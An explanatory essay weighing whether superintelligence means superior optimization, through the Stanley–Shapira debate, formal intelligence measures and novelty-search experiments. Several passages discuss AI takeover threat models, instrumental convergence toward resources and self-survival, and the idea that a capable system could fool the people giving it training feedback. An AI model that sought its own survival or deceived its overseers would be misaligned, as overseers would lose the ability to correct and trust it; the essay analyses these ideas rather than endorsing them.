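# Would superintelligence be a far better optimizer than humans, and is optimization what makes minds intelligent?

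## What is the disagreement about?

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive task. Nobody has built one. A free chess program on a phone will beat the world champion, and a single superintelligence would have roughly the same advantage over the best chemists, lawyers, generals and negotiators. People who expect such systems disagree about what would make them powerful. One camp thinks a superintelligence would be, above all, a far better optimizer than any human, able to pick an outcome and steer the world there with plans that people could not match. But the computer scientist Kenneth Stanley thinks invention is the most impressive thing minds do, that it comes from exploring without a fixed goal, and that no mind can see far enough ahead to plan its way to distant discoveries.

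Connor Leahy, who campaigns on the risks of AI, summarized the usual argument for catastrophe on the podcast Clearer Thinking. He said that humans control the planet and chimpanzees do not because intelligence lets humans get what they want, and that engineers are now building machines that could do this better. That argument fails as it stands if a superintelligence would not plan better than people or would not pursue goals at all. Safeguards against a relentless planner may then address the wrong problem.

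### The terms

Optimization is search or action that leads to outcomes higher on some stated or implied ranking from worse to better. A navigation app does this when it compares routes to the airport and picks the quickest. Optimization power measures the strength of such a process, roughly by how unlikely it is that chance would produce a result at least as good.

An objective is a target not yet reached, against which someone measures progress. For example, a person who wants to lose ten kilos can track progress on a bathroom scale. *Open-Ended A.I*, a SuperDataScience podcast episode with Stanley, uses weight loss as its example of a "modest" objective. Stanley accepts objectives of that size, where the means are already available. But he does not count survival as an objective of evolution, because the first cell had already achieved it. He calls survival a constraint that every later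 creature has to meet.

Exploration means trying options whose value is unknown, in order to learn or to find something new. It is compatible with having a goal. For example, a driver might try an unfamiliar back road to see if it gets them to work sooner.

Divergent search spreads out toward what is new or interesting instead of closing in on one target. For example, a child with a box of bricks builds a tower, notices that the fallen tower looks like a bridge, builds a better bridge, and then wants a river, which the child hadn't planned at the start.

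The same thing can happen at work. Lila Sciences' *What's a Science Startup Doing with an Open-Endedness Team?* (2026) describes Thomas Sheppard, an undergraduate intern at a company that made industrial diamonds and used machine learning to optimize its recipes. The company's rule was to throw out any batch that looked sub-par. The crystals in one such batch were so strange that Sheppard kept analysing them anyway. A search that followed only the score would have thrown them out.

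Stanley calls what he studies open-endedness, the continued production of things that are new to an observer and that the observer can learn from. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) formally define it by these two conditions, novelty and learnability. Both are necessary, so television static doesn't qualify, because it never repeats but contains nothing to learn, and neither does a textbook, which teaches a good deal but then stops being new. The history of science meets both conditions through stepping stones, which are intermediate discoveries that make later ones possible, often in ways nobody foresaw.

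### The debate between Stanley and Shapira

Liron Shapira and Stanley debated the two views in *Debate with a former OpenAI Research Team Lead* (Shapira, 2025), an episode of the podcast Doom Debates. Shapira, the host, is a software entrepreneur who has followed arguments about AI risk since 2007 and belongs to PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of more powerful systems. Stanley led the Open-Endedness Team at OpenAI from 2020 to 2022. Before that he was a professor at the University of Central Florida and ran core AI research at Uber. He co-wrote *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, which argues that setting an ambitious objective tends to ruin one's chances of reaching it. Jim O'Shaughnessy, host of the podcast Infinite Loops, summed up the reason in the episode *What if our objective-driven culture is stifling our creativity?* He said that such objectives keep people from seeing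 the stepping stones that make breakthroughs possible.

Shapira starts from a definition of intelligence. In an earlier podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Liron Shapira on Superintelligence Goals*, he describes it as the ability to work backwards from a desired end state to the actions that would bring it about from today's world, and to do this more effectively than other people. He thinks of the universe as a video game in which some players are better than others.

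He tracks progress in this game along two dimensions, depth and breadth. Depth is how well a system achieves goals within one domain. Stockfish in chess and AlphaGo in Go already have far more depth than humans. Breadth is the range of domains a system can handle, which language models greatly increased. He argues that humans will remain dominant only until one system has enough of both.

In a 2026 conversation with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, Shapira predicted a kind of Moore's law for achieving goals, with the best agents getting rapidly better at making the future fit their specifications (Shapira, in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*). Against Stanley, he defended a strong version of this view, arguing that a superintelligence would be a super-optimizer with enough foresight to skip steps that human inventors had to take. He said that if it were dropped into the nineteenth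 century, it could have built a modern electronic computer without developing vacuum tubes first.

Stanley accepts that superintelligence is possible and could be dangerous. He told Shapira that there is some room above human intelligence, and that some form of intelligence could dominate people as people dominate monkeys. But he thinks its advantage would come from creativity. In his view, prolific invention is the most distinctive trait of human intelligence, so a system without it would not deserve to be called superintelligent. A superintelligence would choose what to do next by what looked interesting, with no destination in mind. Better optimization would contribute little, because it could not see from existing technologies which later ones are possible. An AI would form better hypotheses than a human scientist, but it would still have to test them one after another.

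Shapira then asked Stanley whether some AI would dominate humans in optimization power, setting aside whether that mattered. Stanley said no. Shapira asked whether humans were then at or near the peak. "We might be, but I don't know," Stanley replied, adding that he did not picture an infinite ladder, since nobody can see the stepping stones ahead.

Stanley's two answers are hard to reconcile. Someone who does not know where the upper limit of optimization lies cannot rule out that a machine will far surpass humans before reaching it. Stanley had also agreed that humans optimize better than chimpanzees, so at least one large improvement has already happened, and he gave no reason specific to optimization for thinking it was the last. The most charitable reading is that his "no" depends entirely on how unpredictable the future is. Past some point, extra planning ability would not help, because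 the facts a planner needs are not available until somebody runs the experiment. That position is respectable, but it makes his "no" only as strong as the case for unpredictability, which is strongest for inventions decades away and much weaker for next month's negotiations.

### Four separate claims

The two men talked past each other partly because they were arguing about four questions at once: what intelligence consists of, how much room there is to improve on human planning, how far ahead it is possible to predict, and whether a superintelligence would pursue goals. Answering one of these settles much less about the others than either man's overall view suggests.

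**What intelligence consists of.** The disagreement is partly about how to use the word "intelligence", as Shapira more or less acknowledges. He told the Future of Life Institute that any definition of intelligence is fine and that he picked his because it predicts who will outmaneuver whom. Stanley instead wants to explain where new things come from. In O'Reilly's *Open-endedness*, he, Joel Lehman and Lisa Soros write that evolution is worth imitating because it invented all of nature, regardless of how well it optimizes for any particular problem.

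The underlying factual question is whether human success comes mainly from steering toward goals or from something else, such as a culture that accumulates discoveries. Shapira finds "culture" too vague to count as a rival explanation. He says it amounts to accumulated knowledge, communication and working in parallel, all of which machines can have. Even if he is right, he has shown only that machines could share in what culture provides, not that what it provides is optimization.

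One can accept Stanley's answer here without accepting the rest of his view. Hughes and colleagues agree with him that open-endedness is an essential property of any superhuman AI, but a system could be both open-ended and a superb planner. Shapira raised this possibility with Stanley during the debate and did not get a clear reply.

Part of the disagreement is about **headroom**, the distance between the best human performance and the best possible performance at a task. Headroom varies greatly between tasks. It is zero at noughts and crosses, which any attentive adult already plays perfectly, but it turned out to be large at chess. The question "Are humans near the peak of optimization power?" is therefore about an average over tasks that nobody has listed, which may be one reason Stanley could not answer it.

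In his conversation with Shapira, Goertzel called it absurd to think humans are anywhere near the maximum of general intelligence. Evolution did not make the cheetah as fast as physics allows, and physics also allows many orders of magnitude more information processing than a brain performs. This is a good argument about computation but a weaker one about planning, because a planner can run out of usable information long before it runs out of computing power.

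**How far foresight can reach.** Shapira thinks past generations failed to foresee the computer because they were not clever enough. Stanley thinks the reason lies in the world itself, and that people can tell what a discovery will lead to only when they are already very close to the result. If Stanley is right, a superintelligence could not design the next century's technology in advance. But it might still outdo humans, just as a chess engine can win by seeing somewhat further than its opponent, without seeing to the end of the game. Stanley's claim limits how far anyone can see, while Shapira's definition is about who does better than others. A reader can therefore accept Stanley's limit and still expect people to lose to a superintelligence in most contests that last weeks or months.

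Someone might also hold the reverse combination of views, that distant consequences are predictable in principle but human institutions, with their models and markets, already capture most of the gains from predicting them. That person would agree with Shapira that long foresight is possible, but not that it leaves much room to improve on what humans already do.

**Whether a superintelligence would pursue goals.** Shapira asked Stanley about instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with almost any final goal would seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival. Stanley again answered no, though tentatively ("I think my answer here is no"). He expects a superintelligence to have interests rather than goals.

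Goertzel reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite view of headroom. He is the clearest evidence that someone can accept that a superintelligence would be a far better optimizer without accepting that optimization is what makes minds intelligent. Shapira suggested that, on Goertzel's view, the optimization power of AI systems would rise exponentially but this wasn't the point, and Goertzel agreed. He compared it to his ability to beat his five-year-old daughter and her friends at freeze tag, which is real but doesn't sum up what he has done with his life. He thinks a superintelligence will probably find the notion of achieving goals rather silly. His underlying complaint, in *Open-Ended Motivations*, is that the usual picture treats a goal as distinct from the system that pursues it. That separation makes it possible to imagine a vastly superhuman machine that wants only paperclips.

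In the freeze-tag comparison, however, the father is still able to win, and the children are safe because of what he cares about. Goertzel accepts this. He agreed with Shapira that a superintelligence could kill everyone, but they disagreed about whether it would. He also accepted that a system growing in a complicated world would achieve many complex goals along the way, whatever its designers or philosophers called them.

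Shapira's definition does not by itself imply that a system has goals of its own either. A navigation app finds excellent routes, but only after someone enters a destination. To get from optimization power to a machine with dangerous aims of its own, Shapira relies on further premises. One is that a narrow system tends to acquire general goal-achieving skills when it is made good enough. For example, a self-driving car must learn to read other drivers' gestures to master the last one per cent of situations. Another is that training by human feedback stops working once a system can fool the people who give the feedback. Those premises may be true, but they concern how engineers build AI systems, and someone who accepts his definition of intelligence can still reject them.

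Stanley described open-endedness as a different kind of danger that almost nobody was studying, and he never offered the absence of goals as a reassurance. He declined to give Shapira a probability of doom but said it was certainly above zero. Worry about AI was a large part of why he was not working in the field at the time. He has since returned to it and now leads the open-endedness group at Lila Sciences, a company that wants to automate scientific research. He describes open-ended search as core infrastructure for what the company calls "scientific superintelligence".

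## What does it mean to measure intelligence as optimization?

Shapira defines intelligence as skill at working backwards from a desired end state. With this definition, he can call one player better than another, but he has no unit for measuring the gap. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the best-known people warning that AI could kill everyone, proposed a unit in *Optimization* (2008). He scores a result by how rarely chance would produce one at least as good.

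### Counting bits

Suppose a paper plane has ten optional creases, and a child can fold or skip each one. That makes 2^10, or 1,024, possible planes. Someone flies them all and ranks them by distance. To score the child's plane, count the planes that fly at least as far (including the child's own), divide by the total, and take the negative base-2 logarithm:

bits = −log2(outcomes ranked at least as high ÷ all outcomes)

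If the child's plane came fourth, the fraction of planes that did at least as well is 4/1,024, or one in 256. Since 256 is 2 to the power of 8, the plane scores 8 bits. The best plane scores 10, and one exactly halfway down scores 1. Each extra bit means that half as many planes did at least as well.

We can't count outcomes that vary continuously, such as the angle of a wing. Instead, we have to decide how much weight to give each range of angles, which mathematicians call choosing a measure.

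Random guessing provides a baseline. The best of N random draws usually lands somewhere around the top 1/N of all outcomes, which scores about log2 N bits. A thousand draws reach about 10 bits, a million about 20 and a billion about 30, so a thousand times more guessing always adds only about 10 bits. A computer that had tried a billion random strings of twenty letters every second since the Big Bang would have reached about 88 bits, still short of the 94 needed to find one particular string.

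People type longer sequences than that all day, so they must be doing more than guessing. The structure of their search helps them much more than its volume. If each crease adds or removes a fixed distance, regardless of the other creases, the child can fly the plain plane, then fly it with each crease folded by itself, and after eleven flights work out which of the 1,024 planes is best. Picking the best of eleven random planes would give about 3.5 bits of optimization instead of 10. But if each plane's distance were assigned at random, the child could do no better than to try planes one at a time.

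Yudkowsky uses the same distinction to answer creationists. Shaking a box of atoms would never produce a rabbit, but natural selection keeps the chance mutations that work and builds on them.

A superintelligence that made a million times as many blind guesses as people do would gain about 20 bits of optimization over them. To gain much more, it would have to notice regularities that people miss, or make better use of the ones they know. It could therefore gain little more in a domain with few regularities.

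### Efficient and across domains

In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky suggests measuring intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources used, rather than by bits alone. Counting only bits, someone who flew all 1,024 planes would get the same perfect 10 as the child who needed eleven flights. On that basis he calls evolution stupid by human standards because it used up a whole planet's organisms over an immense time, even though it produced butterflies, which no engineer can build.

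He also requires breadth, which IBM's chess computer Deep Blue lacked. His follow-up post, *Measuring Optimization Power*, gives the full definition of intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* he quotes a similar idea from the AI researchers Lenat and Feigenbaum, who wrote about quickly finding an adequate solution in a search space that looks immense beforehand.

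The division gives odd results if taken literally. Ten random draws yield about 3.3 bits, or a third of a bit per draw. A million draws yield 20 bits, or 0.00002 per draw. By this measure, the shorter search is more than ten thousand times as intelligent, even though both use the same method. A fairer test gives every searcher the same budget and compares how good their results are.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, leave efficiency out of their definition of intelligence. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence* adds that efficiency matters only for intermediate goals, since resources are worth saving only if the agent wants them for something else. Leaving efficiency out is more useful for anyone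 worried about being outmatched, because a company that loses its market to a superintelligence suffers the same loss however much electricity the machine uses.

It is also hard to tell intelligence apart from other advantages. In the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, the economist Robin Hanson asked how optimization power differs from wealth and power, which also let people bring about unlikely things. Another commenter imagined telling the village idiot the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. The money would let him steer the world further than Einstein could, without making him any cleverer. One solution is to compare agents that have the same options, so that the score reflects only how well each one chooses.

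### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter started from what other people meant by the word. They collected definitions by psychologists and AI researchers, looked for what these had in common, and settled on an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for it is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

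- **π** is the agent. It can be anything that chooses its next action from the history so far, including a person pressing keys.
- **μ** is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. A chess environment, for example, could pay the agent for winning.
- **E** contains every environment whose behaviour a computer program could describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
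- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- **K(μ)** is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit. An environment that takes 30 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 40.

The sum, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

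Legg and Hutter weight the environments partly because infinitely many of them can't all count equally in a finite sum. They also want to reward the use of Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits those numbers and gives 58 as the next number, but that answer would be scored as wrong on an intelligence test.

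The formula ranks simple agents sensibly. Deep Blue scores very low because it is useless outside chess, and it ranks below a basic learner that only keeps a table of which actions brought rewards after which observations. Planning ahead also raises the score. Legg and Hutter describe a playground slide where an agent gets a small reward each turn it rests at the bottom. Climbing brings no reward until the agent slides down and gets a much larger one. An agent that looks only one step ahead stays at the bottom, except for occasional random moves, while one that looks two steps ahead climbs.

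Hutter's theoretical agent, AIXI, gets the highest possible score. It considers every environment that fits its history, favours the simpler ones, and picks the action with the best expected future reward. No computer could run it, because no program can calculate K in general. This also makes it hard to test real agents. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) acknowledges that turning the formula into a practical test is not straightforward.

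Legg and Hutter also allow that something might be intelligent in an abstract sense without having an objective, but they say that nobody could observe such intelligence and that it would have no practical consequence. That is too quick, because an observer can check Hughes and colleagues' two conditions for open-endedness, novelty and learnability, without knowing what objective a system has or whether it has one.

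### Prediction and steering

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe intelligence as two kinds of work, predicting the world and steering it. For example, a doctor predicts how an infection will develop and steers when she picks a drug to clear it. Two skilled doctors with the same evidence should make similar forecasts, but they may still have different aims, since one may want the longest possible life for the patient and the other the least painful one.

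Most of Stanley's case is about prediction, but it also bears on steering, because the quality of a plan is limited by the accuracy of the forecasts it relies on.

### Problems with the scores

Both measures depend on choices someone must make before scoring anyone. For Legg and Hutter, the important choice is the programming language, which determines which environments have short descriptions. In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, Hibbard (2008) showed how much this choice can matter by constructing a language in which the one-digit program "1" produces whichever environment one chooses, while the program for every other environment must start with a long string of zeros.

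Suppose the favoured environment is chess and the string is 21 zeros long. An agent's score then includes half of its chess performance, and all other environments together can add less than a millionth. Deep Blue would outscore any general-purpose agent that was noticeably worse at chess. Legg and Hutter concede that changing the language can reorder agents. They expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and simple languages, but they did not have an elegant solution. Hibbard suggests writing environments in an ordinary programming language, with a minimum and a maximum length, so that no single environment dominates the score.

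Hibbard proved that giving every environment equal weight can make the score useless. He considered worlds with finitely many states that never return to the same state, and gave all worlds of the same size the same weight. For every world that gives a reward of 1 after a certain action in a certain state, another gives 0 there and is otherwise identical. An agent passes through each state at most once, so it can't tell from experience which of the two it is in. Gains in one world cancel losses in another, so every agent, however skilled, ends up with the average reward, which is one half if the only rewards are 0 and 1.

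This is a version of the "no free lunch" theorem, which some critics have used to argue that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure because it doesn't weight environments equally. Hibbard similarly concludes that a useful measure has to favour worlds where the past is some guide to the future. So nobody can be a better optimizer in every conceivable world. The claim that a superintelligence would be a better optimizer is about worlds with regularities it can exploit, such as ours.

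Researchers still disagree about whether simplicity is the right way to pick those worlds. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to performance in decision making, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

Yudkowsky's bits depend on how rare a result is, and rarity is a poor guide to difficulty. One commenter compared two tasks that each require ten million binary digits. The first is to make every digit the same. Only two strings qualify, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits. The second is to produce a music file that sounds nice. Far more strings qualify, so success counts as fewer bits, although the task is much harder for people. Yudkowsky replied that the uniform string is harder for a blind searcher, and that people find it easy because they immediately see a short program that writes it. His reply keeps the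 measure consistent, but it means that bits don't show how hard a task is for a particular mind.

The discussion of *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) contains a similar example. A random guess can be just as unlikely to give the missing number in a sum as to satisfy a complicated logical formula, but children learn to solve sums at school, while nobody knows an efficient general method for satisfying such formulas.

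Yudkowsky's formula doesn't account for the number of attempts either. A robot that solves an eight-position puzzle scores 3 bits. Solving it again brings the total to 6, though the robot is no stronger. A low score also doesn't mean that a system is harmless. In another commenter's example, an AI's only goal is that a certain coin not land heads on its next flip. It can score about one bit at most, even if it vaporizes the coin and then builds a giant structure around the sun to help make sure nobody tricked it.

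*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) reviews some fixes. One is to replace counting with the probability that things would have gone this well if the agent had done nothing. Two bits then mean that this probability was one in four. The post also averages the bits over every outcome an action might lead to, so that winning the lottery no longer counts as skill.

But someone still has to specify the default. A commenter pointed out that getting a taco is easier in Berkeley than in a desert, so getting one in the desert should count for more bits. To work out how many more, we must already know what makes tacos hard to get there, which is close to what the measure was meant to reveal.

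Other repairs use utilities, which are numbers for how much better one outcome is than another. One version compares every outcome with the worst one, so adding an imaginary catastrophe that could never happen can change the score. In another, based on work by John Wentworth, doubling all the utilities doubles the score, even though the preferences are exactly the same. The post found no measure without a defect of this sort.

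### Finding new things to want

Yudkowsky's measure in bits depends on a ranking of outcomes, so someone has to know or infer what the agent prefers. Hanson objected that, without limits on which preferences are plausible, an observer could explain any behaviour as the optimization of something. For example, if thirty coin flips give a jumbled sequence, an observer could claim that a powerful mind wanted that exact sequence and exerted 30 bits of optimization to get it. To prevent this, Yudkowsky requires a guess about preferences to improve later predictions by enough to make up for its complexity.

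Measuring intelligence as optimization works well for a chess engine, whose aim stays fixed, but less well for people whose aims change as they learn. A commenter on *Optimization* pointed out that a car-maker already has the concepts needed to describe a good car, while people who set off a technological upheaval may lack the concepts to describe what will matter after it. Yudkowsky answered that people who drill for geothermal energy to light their homes have the same goal as a candle-maker, but reach it through physics the candle-maker never suspected.

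His answer covers light but not radio, which also came out of electricity but which no candle-maker would have ranked. Someone could add radio to the ranking afterwards, but under Yudkowsky's safeguard a preference counts only if it helps to predict what comes next. An inventor therefore gets credit for what she achieves after forming a new aim, but not for forming it. The strange diamonds that Sheppard kept analysing would have come near the bottom of his company's ranking, whatever he learned from them. Stanley's complaint applies most clearly here to the formal definition as well as to the way people talk about it.

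In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet proposes an alternative that keeps the goals but defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it started with and how much experience it had. He argues that developers can produce almost any level of skill at a task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. If two beginners reach the same standard on the violin, one in a year and the other in ten, the first is the better learner. Deep Blue would score poorly on this measure because most of its skill at chess was built in by its engineers rather than learned.

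Legg and Hutter's formula also favours quick learners, but it doesn't discount what the designers built in. Chollet's definition is better for judging how a system will cope with something unfamiliar. It is worse for judging who will win a contest next week, because an opponent's skill matters regardless of how they acquired it. Somebody still has to choose the tasks and decide what counts as success.

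Goertzel once defined intelligence as "achieving complex goals in complex environments", which Legg and Hutter list among the definitions close to their own. He now prefers open-ended intelligence, a concept developed by David Weinbaum (who also writes as Weaver) and Viktoras Veitas. They describe intelligence as a process of self-organization that forms agents, along with the goals and problems that the other definitions take as given. On this view, asking how well an agent achieves a given goal leaves out the earlier process that formed both the agent and the goal.

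In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Goertzel argues that treating intelligence as pure optimization leaves out the experience, embodiment and social life that shape actual minds. He describes open-ended intelligences as seeking both survival and self-transcendence. A critic could say that these are goals too, and that some systems will be better at them than others. But nobody could rank the systems in advance, because what counts as self-transcendence changes as the self changes.

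The drawback is that the account provides no way to tell which of two systems is more intelligent, or by how much. Goertzel also infers that a system able to improve itself would tend toward nuance and away from single-minded pursuit of a goal. A definition can't establish this prediction about which minds engineers will build.

### How much headroom the definitions imply

When the list of outcomes is finite, the scale has a maximum. No paper plane can score more than 10 bits, so the child whose plane came fourth can gain at most 2 more. But those 2 bits might add a centimetre to the distance, or they might double it. *How to measure optimisation power* makes the same point about AI. A machine might find a solution that is ten thousand bits harder to reach than the human one but only slightly better, and that would be no reason to fear it. A commenter there described a problem where solutions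 are worth between 0 and 1 and half of them are worth at least 0.99. One bit of optimization is enough to reach 0.99, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01.

AIXI is at the top of Legg and Hutter's scale, but they don't know where humans would rank. They expect a human to do well in extremely simple environments. In more complex ones, they think people might not score that high compared with some machine-learning algorithms, because so much of the brain is specialized for human senses. IQ scores can't place humans on this scale, since they only rank people against other people. And because no computer can run AIXI, we can infer little from the gap between humans and AIXI about the gap between humans and the best machine anyone could build.

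Learning has limits that no amount of intelligence removes. A person can always find a number between 1 and 1,024 with ten yes-or-no questions by halving the range each time, and even a superintelligence could not guarantee finding it in nine. Nobody knows what the equivalent minimum is for curing a disease or winning an election, or how far above it people are now.

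## Why might pursuing a goal prevent reaching it?

The child with the paper plane could find the best folds in eleven flights because each crease added or removed a fixed distance. Suppose instead that two of the creases each spoil the flight when folded alone, but together form a wing that doubles its distance. A child who keeps only the creases that help will reject both and never find the wing. Stanley and Joel Lehman base the argument of their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* on the view that most ambitious goals are like this.

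### The stepping-stone argument

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, had already made the core of the argument about computer search. It has three premises:

1. Nobody reaches an ambitious goal without first finding certain stepping stones.
2. Some of these stepping stones look nothing like the goal, and nobody can pick them out in advance.
3. People who pursue the goal judge each option by how close it seems to the goal, and drop the ones that score badly.

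It follows that they will drop some of the stepping stones they need, so pursuing the goal keeps them from reaching it.

Lehman and Stanley's everyday example is a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you try to pull your fingers out. You have to push them further in first, which looks like the opposite of progress. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, the mathematician Jeremy Budd and the podcaster Tim Scarfe (2026) point out that YouTube started as a video dating site. They also think the worst way to become a billionaire is to take a normal corporate job and keep trying to raise your salary.

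The third premise is the weakest because it describes only one way of pursuing a goal. Someone who understands finger traps pushes inward because she wants to get out. She judges the move by where it will lead, so pursuing the goal doesn't stop her from reaching it. The argument therefore applies to people who can judge a move only by how closely it resembles the goal. Stanley thinks everyone is in this position when the goal is ambitious, since nobody understands the route until they have nearly finished it.

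### Deceptive objectives

An objective is deceptive when its score rises along paths that lead to dead ends. For example, a robot might start in the bottom left corner of a maze, with the goal in the top left. One corridor runs straight toward the goal but stops at a wall ten steps short of it. The only route that reaches the goal first leads right, until the robot is sixty steps from the goal. If robots score points for finishing close to the goal, one stuck in the dead end will beat one halfway along the route that works.

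Lehman and Stanley built two mazes with dead ends like this. In each maze, a small neural network steers a robot, using six sensors that measure the distance to the nearest walls and four that show the direction of the goal. A program called NEAT searches for a network that can steer well. It keeps a population of 250 networks, tests them in the maze, and lets the best scorers reproduce with small random changes. It starts with very simple networks and gradually adds neurons and connections.

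*Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) explains that the maze is a metaphor for search, not a test of route planning. The dead ends stand for solutions that no small change can improve. Anyone with a map could solve the maze in seconds, but NEAT has no map and is given only a score for each network.

*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that the more ambitious an objective is, the less reliably a rising score shows that you are getting closer to it. A runner who wants to take a minute off her marathon time can measure her progress with a stopwatch, but a medieval alchemist who wanted to turn lead into gold couldn't judge his by how yellow his mixture looked.

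### How novelty search works

Lehman and Stanley's alternative, which they first described in 2008, is novelty search. It keeps NEAT as it is but replaces the score for closeness to the goal with a score for being different. The program repeats these steps:

1. Run each network in the maze and record its behaviour. In the main experiment, this is just the point where the robot ends up.
2. Compare that point with the endpoints of the other robots in the current population, and with an archive of earlier endpoints that were unusual when they first appeared.
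3. Find the nearest of these points and average their distances from the new one. This average is the novelty score.
4. If the score is above a threshold, add the new point to the archive.
5. Let the networks with the highest novelty scores reproduce, again with small random changes.

The formula for the novelty score is:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × Σ dist(x, μᵢ), summed over the k nearest neighbours

Here x is the new behaviour, μᵢ is its i-th nearest neighbour, and dist measures how different two behaviours are. Lehman and Stanley set k to 15 and used squared distances. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose k is 3. A robot that stops 1, 2 and 3 units from its nearest neighbours scores (1 + 4 + 9)/3, or about 4.7. Another that stops 4, 5 and 6 units away scores (16 + 25 + 36)/3, or about 25.7. The archive's threshold started at 6, so only the second robot's behaviour would be added.

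At first, robots that stop in the dead end score well because few others have stopped there. As their endpoints pile up, stopping there scores lower and lower, and a robot that stops anywhere new does better, even if it is further from the goal. Without the archive, the population could go in circles, drifting away from a corner and later scoring well for returning to it as if it were new.

The search doesn't have to try everything, because there are far fewer behaviours than networks. Endlessly many networks steer the robot into the same corner, and after the first few, the rest get almost no reward. NEAT also starts with simple networks, so it exhausts the simple behaviours before the complicated ones. Lehman and Stanley illustrate this with a two-legged robot that at first can only fall over. The search rewards it for falling in new ways until it has used those up, and then the only way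 to do something new is to stay on its feet for a while.

Novelty search still checks whether each robot has reached the goal, but only so that the program can stop when one has.

### What the experiments found

Lehman and Stanley ran each method 40 times on each maze, with up to 250,000 evaluations (tests of a single network) per run. As a control, they also let NEAT pick parents at random.

| Method | Medium maze: runs solved | Medium maze: average evaluations | Hard maze: runs solved | Hard maze: average evaluations |
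|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 | 35,109 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 | not given |
| Random selection | 21 of 40 | not given | 4 of 40 | not given |

(A later passage in the paper gives 4 successes instead of 3 for closeness to the goal on the hard maze.)

On the medium maze, scoring robots by their distance from the goal worked every time, but it took three times as long as novelty search. On the hard maze, scoring by distance did no better than picking parents at random.

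Lehman and Stanley designed these mazes to be deceptive, so the results show how much damage deception can do but not how common it is. As they acknowledge, the distance score would lead a search steadily to the goal in a maze without misleading obstacles. Their second experiment is better evidence of how common deception is because they didn't design the task to be deceptive. They evolved controllers for a simulated two-legged robot that had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could. Over 50 runs, novelty search averaged 4.04 metres, with a best of 13.7, while scoring by distance averaged 2.88 metres, with a best of 6.8. More than 40% of the distance-scored runs settled on gaits of fewer than four steps, probably because lunging forward and falling gains more ground at first than learning to balance.

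These experiments are old, and the networks that solved the medium maze under novelty search had only about 25 connections on average, while modern language models have billions. But the experiments showed that a reasonable-looking score can be useless for guiding a search, even when the same algorithm can solve the problem without it.

### Breeding pictures

Stanley's other main piece of evidence is Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 images, picked one or more as parents, and got a new generation of variations. Users could publish their results for others to breed further. Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011), in *Picbreeder*, present the site as a case study in how people can explore a space of designs together. In *The Picbreeder Experiment*, Stanley counts almost 10,000 images by over 1,000 users after seven years.

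A small network generates each image by computing every point's brightness from its coordinates and its distance from the centre. A single neuron can make a whole picture symmetrical if it responds the same way to the left and right sides.

Most of the images such networks can draw are meaningless blobs, but users still found butterflies, dolphins, cars and apples, rarely by looking for them. The best-known image, a skull, appeared after 74 generations. Its ancestors looked like a crescent, a donut and a dish, and users picked them because they liked them.

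Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested what happens when images like these become targets. They tried to evolve each of six Picbreeder images again with the same algorithm and type of network, but with a formula for similarity to the target in place of the human users. Each target got 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations, with 150 images per generation instead of 15.

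| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Runs that re-evolved it | Average generations in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 of 20 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 of 20 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 of 20 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 of 20 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 of 20 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 of 20 | – |

The algorithm had already produced these images, so the failures can't mean that it is unable to. Woolley and Stanley also argue that a better similarity formula would make things worse. The early ancestors of the eye look nothing like an eye, so the more accurately a formula measures resemblance, the more heavily it penalizes them.

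But the comparison isn't quite fair to searches with objectives, because Woolley and Stanley chose their targets from thousands of images that users had already found. It is much harder to hit one particular image than to find something interesting. Woolley and Stanley say that even a person would find it virtually impossible to breed the skull again from scratch, so Picbreeder was no better at reaching that goal than the automated search was. They reply that we should judge such a system by how reliably it produces interesting things, not by whether it can repeat any of them. That's reasonable if you want a variety of interesting things, but not if you need something specific, such as a cure for a particular disease.

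The experiment also changed two things at once. It gave the search a target, and it replaced people, who recognize a promising face or wing at a glance, with a formula that compares pixels. Woolley and Stanley partly address this by noting that people who came to Picbreeder with a particular picture in mind often found it frustrating. A controlled comparison of users with and without a target would have been stronger evidence.

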